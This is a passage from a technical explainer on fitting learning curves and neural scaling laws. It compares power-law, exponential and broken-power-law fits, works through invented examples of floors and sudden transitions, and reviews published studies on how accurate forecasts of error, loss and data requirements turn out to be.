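Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. The most common are the pure power law, a·n^(−b), and the power law with a floor, c + a·n^(−b). An exponential can also have a floor. A shifted power law, c + a·(n + d)^(−b), stays nearly flat until n is comparable to d. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) proposed an S-shaped formula that starts at the chance level and ends as a power law with a floor.

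The most flexible option joins several power laws. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, multiply a power law by one factor for each change of slope, or break. With one break at n = d, their formula is

c + a·n^(−b₀)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−b₁f).

The exponent is b₀ well before the break and b₀ + b₁ well after it, and a smaller f makes the change sharper. This version has six constants, so testing the fit requires measurements at more than six sizes. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve.

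A close fit is therefore poor evidence that a formula is correct. In an invented example, the true error is 0.05 + 3n^(−0.5) and is measured without noise at the five sizes above. The table compares four least-squares fits to these errors. The r² column gives the share of the variation in the errors that each fit accounts for.

| Function | r² | Forecast for 16,000 from the three smallest sizes | Forecast for 1,024,000 from all five sizes |
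|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.99 | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| Exponential with floor | 0.99 | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Straight line in log n | 0.96 | 4.9% | −3.7% |
| Power law with floor | 1 | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| True error | | 7.4% | 5.3% |

The pure power law and the exponential fit equally well, but one forecast is about three times the other. When the largest sizes are held out of the fit, both functions predict the error there poorly. The power law with a floor predicts it best here only because it generated the data. For a real task, the experimenter can hold out the largest sizes, choose the function that best predicts the error at those sizes, and then refit it to all the data. The held-out range should be as wide as possible, since accurate prediction over a fourfold increase in size is weak evidence of accuracy over a hundredfold increase.

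Published comparisons can disagree because they judge fits differently. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets. One of the formulas fitted well on 86 datasets, and of those, the exponential with a floor had the lowest error on 64 and the power law with a floor on 13. But that study measured only how closely each formula matched the points used to fit it. In a study that tested extrapolation, the power law with a floor did best overall. Hoiem and colleagues predicted the error at one training-set size from the errors at the others, for 16 image classifiers. A formula with an extra term had a higher r² than the power law with a floor (0.999 against 0.998), but its average prediction error was also higher (1.30 percentage points against 1.04).

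The estimated exponent also depends on whether the curve is chosen for its fit to the measured errors or for its forecasts at larger sizes. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained an image model and measured its error on a new classification task. Among power laws with a floor, an exponent of 0.24 fitted best up to 500 million pretraining examples, but 0.40 gave the best forecasts between one and two billion. Halving the error above the floor takes 18 times as much data at the lower exponent and 5.7 times as much at the higher one. The example counts include repeats because the dataset has only 300 million images.

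On the 72 image tasks of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' benchmark, the formula of Caballero and colleagues extrapolated best in 69% of cases, the S-shaped formula in 14%, and the power law with a floor in 4%. On one task, recognising bird species, their relative errors were about 2%, 3% and 9% respectively. The benchmark fits each curve on training-set sizes up to half the largest and tests it on the rest, so these forecasts extend to at most twice the largest size used for fitting.

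### A floor mistaken for a small exponent

The most common serious mistake is to leave the floor out of the fitted curve. In the invented task, the error is 14.5% at 1,000 examples and 9.7% at 4,000. A pure power law through these two points has an exponent of about 0.29, although the true exponent is 0.5. At about one million examples, it predicts an error of 2.0%, but the true error is 5.3%. It also predicts that about 90,000 examples are enough to reach 4% error, although no amount of data can reduce the error that far.

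A third training-set size reveals the problem. At 16,000 training examples, the pure power law predicts an error of 6.6%, but the true error is 7.4%. This gap is about three standard errors with 10,000 test examples, but less than one with 1,000, so an experimenter using the smaller test set would probably miss it.

Three sizes in geometric steps are also enough to calculate the floor. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors at n, rn and r²n, a power law with a floor satisfies

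(e₁ − e₂)/(e₂ − e₃) = r^b,

because subtracting neighbouring errors cancels the floor. Here the differences are 4.74 and 2.37 points, so 4^b = 2 and b = 0.5. The next differences would be half as large each time. They add up to another 2.37 points, which leaves a floor of 5%.

This calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the third measurement is 0.3 points too low (about one standard error with 7,600 test examples), the estimated floor is 3.6% and the exponent is 0.41. If it is 0.3 points too high, the floor is 6.1% and the exponent is 0.60. A target of 4% error then looks achievable with 3.4 million examples in the first case but impossible in the second, although both curves fit their three points exactly.

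Hoiem and colleagues saw the same instability when they repeatedly fitted a curve to four noisy measurements. The estimated error floor varied widely, but forecasts for training sets four times larger stayed fairly accurate. They therefore advise against comparing floors or exponents between models, and instead report the error at a fixed n and the curve's local slope.

Language models have the same problem. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes, leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They also warn that subtracting an estimated floor before fitting a straight line requires an extremely accurate estimate, because little loss remains where the curve is lowest.

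### Locating a sudden transition

When the error drops suddenly, the sample complexity can be read from the point where the curve crosses the target error. Suppose the target is 25% and a two-class task has an error of 46% at 2,000 examples and 8% at 4,000. Interpolating on a logarithmic n axis puts the crossing at about 2,900, but the measurements only show that it lies between 2,000 and 4,000. Testing the geometric midpoint, about 2,830, narrows the range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.41, and two more midpoints narrow it to 1.09. If each run either succeeds or fails completely, reporting the size at which half of the runs succeed is clearer.

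If the task comes in several sizes, the error curves for different sizes may cross, which locates the transition without requiring a choice of target error. This happens with the conjunctions described earlier when the true rule is "always yes" and the learner chooses the worst surviving rule. When error is plotted against n/log₂N, where N is now the number of features, the curves for different N cross at n/log₂N = 1, where the error is 39%, and they become steeper there as N increases.

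A stricter test is to divide n by the formula and check whether the curves for all task sizes coincide. They should if the formula gives the right number of examples for every size and the drop keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. Cagnetta and colleagues tested c·m^L this way for the Random Hierarchy Model. Dividing n doesn't make the conjunction curves coincide, because their drops have a constant width in n, but subtracting log₂N from n does.

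The test can separate two formulas only if the tasks vary enough for their predictions to differ measurably. Suppose someone varies the number of synonyms m from 4 to 16 in the three-layer task and keeps the number of classes c equal to m. Then c·m^L grows 256-fold and the rival formula √c·m^L grows 128-fold. Because these differ by only a factor of two, thresholds known to within 10% could separate the formulas, but thresholds known only to within a factor of two could not. The experimenter also has to measure the constant in front of the formula, because coinciding curves don't determine it.

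Before the drop begins, there is almost nothing to fit. Take the formula with one break, and let the error be

0.5·(1 + (n/d)^5)^(−0.4).

Test error starts at 50% and falls to 0.5% at n = 10d. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error near chance is 0.5 points, so the curve stays within two standard errors of chance until n reaches about 0.55d. If the measurements stop at 10,000 training examples and all lie at chance, d is probably above 18,000, but 20,000 and 20 billion fit equally well. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports the same problem with real image and text datasets, where extrapolation was poor until the measurements had left the initial plateau.

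An easier version of the task can sometimes supply the missing information. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave hints, such as part of a worked solution, to language models that scored near zero on a test. When models could see half of the words in each solution, they scored above 7% on a set of school mathematics problems from about a thousandth of the computing power at which the unaided score started to rise. The researchers fit a single S-shaped function of computing power and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast the unaided score.

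Across several model families and three tests, the median error of these forecasts was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary fit. In one case the researchers predicted a score of 25.9% to within 3 points from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They selected combinations of model family and test in which some models scored zero and others did not, where ordinary fits are weakest. The method also assumes that hints and computing power can replace each other at a constant rate, which held better for some models than others. The researchers varied computing power, and nobody has shown that the same method would locate a threshold in n.

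### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) used extrapolation to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. The paper assumed that as the training-set size n grows, test error falls toward a limit c as c + a·n^(−b), while training error rises toward the same limit as c − a·n^(−b). The average of the two errors is then c, and half their difference is a·n^(−b), so c and b can be estimated separately without measurements at very large n. From three smaller training sets, the researchers predicted that after training on all 60,000 digits, the new network's error would be less than half the old network's, and the full run agreed well with this prediction. The method fails for modern networks that fit their training data perfectly, because their training error is zero at every n.

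Predicting how much data a model needs is harder than predicting its error. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) fitted four functions to the accuracy of image models, including the power law with a constant term and a function based on the arctangent, which rises and levels off. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of their accuracy forecasts for larger parts of ImageNet.

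| Share of ImageNet used for the fit | Power law | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 |

About 900,000 images are enough for 67% accuracy. Curves fitted using 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but misjudged the number of images needed for 67% by 120,000 to 310,000. Accuracy rises so slowly in this range that a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of images. With 10% of the data, an arctangent curve gave the best accuracy forecasts but by far the worst estimate of the images needed, at 4.5 million.

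Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting after each. In simulations on ImageNet, following the power law's estimates yielded, in the worst case, only 43% of the necessary images with one round and 85% with five. Aiming slightly above the target, by a margin tuned on another dataset, raised the 85% to 107%. With a single round, the same kind of margin could mean collecting far too much data, about 25 times the necessary amount on one collection of driving scenes.

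With only a few examples per class, the learning curve is often still bending. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues fit a curved section followed by a straight one on logarithmic axes. They can't tell where the bend ends from the small training sets, so a separate model estimates this from the learning curves of other datasets. They tested the method on 16 image tasks, mostly fitting the curve to one to five examples per class. The average error in predicted accuracy was 9.2 points with the power law and 5.8 with the new formula. It would have been 3.8 if the best position of the bend had been known. In one example, the power law overestimated the data requirement 12-fold and the new formula 1.9-fold. Collecting less data whenever the forecast was uncertain, then refitting, reduced the overestimate to 1.2-fold.

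Most recent tests concern language models and put computing power, or model size and data together, on the horizontal axis. Forecasts of test loss can be accurate. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of 112 high-compute training runs from runs that used less compute, with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the formula used for Chinchilla. But a small error in the loss can produce a much larger error in the estimated amount of text. If the loss is 2.5, the floor is 2.0 and the data exponent is 0.28, an error of 0.60% in the loss changes the estimate by 11%, and an error four times as large changes it by about half.

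Comparing two methods is even harder, because the point where their curves cross depends on a small difference between two forecasts. In an example from *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), the fitted curves crossed at more than ten times the computing power at which the measured curves crossed.

Reporting only one fitted curve also hides the fact that many others fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four published sets of training runs. They searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns, and extended them to 300 times the largest computing power measured. The most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power they predicted for a given target loss. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example,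 two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits is therefore safer, although that range doesn't account for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

Many published fits can't be checked this way. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that they often omit details needed to reproduce the result. It offers a checklist covering the training runs, the formula and the fitting method.

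Scores on particular tasks are less predictable than test loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had related language models' scores to their pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no trend. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) found smaller extrapolation errors when the formula included both the score from guessing and a ceiling below 100%.

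The same task can also show a different pattern in another laboratory. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different models and different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of pretraining loss. The other group's models covered a wider range, and the trend was visible in their results.
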